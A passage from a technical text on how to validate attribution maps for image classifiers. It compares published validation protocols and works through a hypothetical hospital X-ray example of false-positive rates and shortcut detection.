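Asking people to choose between a faulty model and a sound one may test an explanation better than asking them to rate a single model. A rating depends on how cautious a person is, and an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything lowers the ratings of faulty and sound models alike. When people have to choose, general suspicion doesn't help them, and guessing picks the sound model half the time. But a hospital usually has only one model to judge.

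## Proposed sequences of tests for validating an attribution method

Several research groups have proposed procedures for validating attribution methods. The procedures differ mainly in what comes first, and some groups reject evidence that others require.

### Defining the question before choosing a method

Haufe and colleagues think the field works in the wrong order. Researchers usually invent an algorithm and then look for datasets on which it seems to work, so they can choose the experiments and scores that favour it. They point out that LIME came without a definition of which features it ought to highlight, so nothing could count as a wrong answer. They suggest six steps instead:

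1. Find out what the users of the explanation need to know.
2. Turn that need into a formal problem.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse the method mathematically.
5. Test it on data with a known ground truth.
6. Improve secondary qualities, such as robustness.

The second step can show that the available information is not enough to answer the question. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and others on advising people whom a model has rejected, such as loan applicants. Karimi and others defined the problem as finding the smallest intervention that would change the decision, and showed that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of the causal relations in the data, which observational data alone cannot provide. A weakness of this step is that nobody can prove that a formal problem captures what users wanted to know. Haufe and colleagues recommend that people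 from several disciplines and professions agree on the formal problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues also start with the question, but they want users to narrow it to an end task with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the output changes by more than 1% when certain pixels change by 5%. Users can then measure the sensitivity and specificity of both an attribution method and direct queries to the model on that task. They stress that without strong knowledge of the data and the model, nobody can tell in advance whether a method suits the task. The reference input also matters. In their experiments, integrated gradients generally did worse with a reference of all zeros than with one made of each feature's minimum value.

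The two proposals can lead to opposite conclusions about a map that highlights a suppressor variable. The map is right if the end task is to find features that change the output, but wrong by the standard of Haufe and colleagues. More testing can't settle which standard to use, so a hospital has to decide which question it is asking before testing.

### Known networks or the network in use

Zhou and colleagues want every new attribution method to pass tests against ground truth before anyone deploys it. They also recommend that developers do a "dry run" before analysing their own model, by training models that are guaranteed to use certain known features and checking that the planned method highlights them.

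Gevaert and colleagues prefer to test on the user's own data and network, mainly because results vary between datasets. DeepSHAP, which takes much more computation than DeepLIFT, gave the better map for 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs by most scores, but DeepLIFT did better on most images of handwritten digits. Someone who chose a method from a public ranking could therefore use more computation and get worse maps. Gevaert and colleagues left out Yang and Kim's planted objects because that test gives scores only for its own dataset. Their procedure has four steps: choose a baseline, such as a random map or an edge detector; choose the scores; test every method against the baseline; and compare the best methods image by image.

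Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, propose a similar procedure for climate science. They doubt that exact ground truth is available for deep networks, since it would require either perfect knowledge of how a network processes information or a specially engineered network. They suggest that researchers instead choose the properties that matter for their task, score each method relative to a random map, and rank the methods.

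Their case study shows the risk of doing without ground truth. They trained networks to recognise the decade from a map of simulated annual temperatures. One score measured whether attribution maps highlighted part of the North Atlantic, where cooling is a known feature of climate change. All the methods scored low, and Bommer and colleagues suggested that they might have chosen the region badly. They then selected a version of LRP based on its other scores, and concluded from one of its maps that the network depends heavily on the North Atlantic. That may be true, but they could have tested it directly by replacing that region's temperatures with those from another decade and running the network again.

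Choosing the scores also requires ground truth. When the choice isn't obvious, Gevaert and colleagues recommend a pilot study to find scores that rank the methods consistently across images and overlap little with each other. But a score that always rated the smoothest map highest could give the same ranking for every image and still be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by calibrating such scores on cases with known answers before using them on natural data. A hospital could run several removal tests on networks with planted features, keep the tests that rank the methods correctly, and apply only those to its own network. Few tests may pass this selection, since none of the three removal tests in AttributionLab would have.

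Haufe and colleagues object more fundamentally that removal tests reward methods that highlight suppressors, because removing a suppressor makes a model's predictions worse. The objection is sound if the map is supposed to show which features are associated with the label, but not if it is supposed to show which features the model relies on.

### Usefulness and full reporting

Casper and colleagues judge tools by whether they help people find faults in a network. Sarpong and Commey describe a related test, in which the scores must help repair the network. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez penalised a network during training for having large gradients at features that annotators had marked as irrelevant. If this makes the network rely less on a known shortcut, the gradients must have carried useful information about that shortcut.

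Usefulness is a good standard for a debugging tool, but it doesn't establish faithfulness. A map that highlights anything conspicuous can lead people to a real shortcut, as probably happened with the horse and the watermark. A fair test should also compare the maps with a simpler method, such as looking through the test images that the network gets wrong, which might reveal as many faults. Haufe and colleagues illustrate a further problem with user tests by citing a study in which Bansal and others found that people accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct.

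Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. The items cover the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature, the reference, how the method represents a missing feature, and the path or sampling. They also cover the axioms the method satisfies, its approximation error, a randomisation check, at least one score each for faithfulness and stability, and the known ways the method can fail. In one example, Sarpong and Commey describe exact Shapley values for a credit model with 14 columns and 1,000 reference records, and warn that the income and debt-to-income ratio columns have a correlation of 0.71.

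The checklist would help other researchers reproduce a map and see which question it can be used to answer. The same details could also help them investigate disagreements between methods. Two methods conflict only if they explain the same output in terms of the same set of features, use the same references and definition of a missing feature, and differ by more than approximation error can explain.

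However, the checklist's examples include no independent evidence of what the model relies on, and no scores for random maps.

### A combined protocol

The following protocol combines steps from several of these proposals and adds controls that the earlier experiments showed to be necessary.

1. State the claim, including the kind of network, data and feature. "If the map highlights the corner, the network's output depends on the timestamp" is specific enough to test.
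2. Obtain independent evidence of which calibration networks rely on the feature, preferably by editing images.
3. Include networks that are known not to rely on the feature, and test them on images that contain it.
4. Fix the score, the threshold and the method's settings before making the final maps.
5. Compare the method with an edge filter and with direct queries to the network.
6. Repeat the test on newly trained networks and other features.
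7. Argue separately, under a stated standard, whether the feature is justified.

A 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues shows why the second step is necessary. In the training images, every dog and bird appeared on a background that matched its class. The networks were accurate on the backgrounds alone, so the researchers concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. But Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone, so a map that highlighted the animal could have been right.

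The fourth step prevents researchers from choosing a threshold after seeing which one makes their method look good. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds for each method, which shows how much freedom researchers have. Plotting the results for all 40 is a fair way to compare methods, but a hospital has to use one threshold, and it should choose that threshold on different networks from those it uses to measure the error rates.

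*UNMASK* (2026), a system that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, applies the same principle to candidate shortcuts. It divides the data into a discovery set and a validation set. To pass the discovery stage, a pattern must occur in a minimum number of texts and be associated strongly enough with a label. The association must also remain statistically significant after correction for the number of patterns tested. The system then checks whether the association replicates independently in the validation set. These tests show only that a pattern is informative, not that a classifier relies on it.

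The result from one network can be atypical, so researchers have to repeat the test on new networks. Zhou and colleagues showed this with a variant of their beer-review experiment in which only the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label. In the first network they trained, all the attention fell on those articles, which would have been an excellent result for attention as an attribution method. They then trained ten more networks, and across all 11, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every network was over 97% accurate.

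### What a highlighted timestamp is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why the third step matters. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that its X-ray network relies on a timestamp. In calibration, its attribution method highlighted the timestamp in 80% of the networks that relied on it. The false-positive rate is the share of networks that did not rely on the timestamp but whose maps highlighted it.

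Of 1,000 such networks, the 300 that rely on the timestamp would produce 240 maps that highlight it. If the false-positive rate is 60%, the other 700 would produce 420 more, so only 240 of the 660 maps that highlight the timestamp would come from networks that rely on it. If the rate is 10%, the other 700 would produce 70, so 240 of 310 would.

| False-positive rate | Probability of reliance if the map highlights the timestamp | If it does not |
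|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 10% | 77% | 9% |

A highlighted timestamp should barely change what the hospital believes if it comes from the first method, but it is a serious warning if it comes from the second. A benchmark that included only networks with the shortcut would not show this difference, because both methods would score 80%.

The error rates also need to be estimated from enough networks. If 2 of 20 control networks give a false alarm, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. The probability of reliance after an alarm could then be from 52% to 97%, even if the 80% is exact. With 10 false alarms from 100 networks, the range narrows to between 66% and 87%. Testing more images on the same 20 networks would not narrow it in the same way, because results from one network all reflect that network's peculiarities.

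The hospital could also test the timestamp by covering it with background and running the network again. Suppose this edit test detects 95% of the networks that rely on the timestamp and falsely flags 2% of the others, and that its errors are independent of the map's. A positive edit test would raise the probability from 36% to 96%, or from 77% to 99%. Without any map, it would raise the probability from the original 30% to 95%. The map therefore adds little once someone suspects the timestamp and can remove it cleanly.

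Searching maps for unsuspected shortcuts produces false alarms even if the hospital checks each candidate region with an edit test. If it edits 50 regions that the network doesn't use, a 2% false-positive rate gives one false alarm on average. It should repeat any positive test on new images, much as *UNMASK* does with its second dataset.

### From benchmark networks to a deployed one

The calculation assumes that error rates from the calibration networks also apply to the hospital's network. This is the hardest step to justify, because the hospital uses the map when it does not know what its network relies on. If the true false-positive rate is 30% instead of 10%, the probability that the network relies on a highlighted timestamp falls from 77% to 53%. If the false-positive rate is above 34%, a highlighted timestamp is more likely to be a false alarm than a real shortcut.

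There are good reasons to expect such shifts. In the bird experiments, SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of alteration. Bommer and colleagues found that one version of LRP was the best method at highlighting the North Atlantic on their simpler network but the second worst on a convolutional one. Faithfulness scores were more similar across the two networks, so some results may carry over better than others.

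Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that researchers cannot call a network's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays, then fine-tuned them in a second phase of training in which more of the weights could change. They made maps before and after fine-tuning with Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, a related method that weights each position by its own gradient. They compared the maps only for the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table gives the overlap between the highlighted regions (IoU) and the correlation between the full maps. Higher values mean that the maps changed less.

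| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

By overlap, InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting base their argument on this difference. The correlations suggest that stability depends on the score as well as on the network and the method, because by correlation ResNet50V2 was the most stable network with both methods, although it came last by overlap. Overlap also needs a baseline, because two unrelated maps that each highlight 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67.

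The study covers only two related methods and three networks, and Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that it measures consistency, not correctness. Fine-tuning changes a network, so a faithful map may have to change too. But their reasoning applies equally to error rates. A false-positive rate of 10%, measured with certain settings on a certain kind of network, is weak evidence of the method's error rate with other settings or on other kinds of network.

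They want researchers to test claims with at least two methods that have different mathematical foundations, or to limit the claims to the method they used. The second option is enough for a hospital that shows its doctors only one kind of map. Agreement between two methods would not show how often either is wrong.

The case for transfer is strongest when the calibration networks closely resemble the deployed one. The hospital can use the same architecture, the same training procedure and its own X-rays, and plant marks that match plausible shortcuts in size, brightness and position, including faint ones. For some of the networks, it should also keep the real signs of disease informative about the training labels. Training on random labels doesn't teach a network to use those signs, so the network may behave differently from one that combines a shortcut with real evidence.

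The hospital can then test whether the error rates transfer from one kind of mark to another. It could measure them with timestamps, arrows and stripes, use the results to predict the rates for a fourth kind of mark, and check the prediction. If the prediction fails for a mark the hospital planted, the hospital has little reason to trust a similar prediction for a shortcut that nobody has identified.

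Edit tests on the deployed network provide the most direct support. The hospital could choose regions at random, some highlighted and some not, replace each with a realistic alternative, and record whether the output changes. This gives error rates for the deployed network itself, so the hospital only has to assume that untested regions resemble tested ones. As in any removal test, realistic replacements are hard to find, especially for part of a lung.

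Even a well-supported error rate no longer applies once the system changes. Elangovan and Ting give the example of a medical device that regulators approve with Grad-CAM maps, after which a hospital switches to LayerCAM. Doctors would then see maps that no regulator had assessed, even though the network was the same. They want approval to specify the attribution method and any change of method to require new validation. Retraining the network or changing the reference input should also require new validation.
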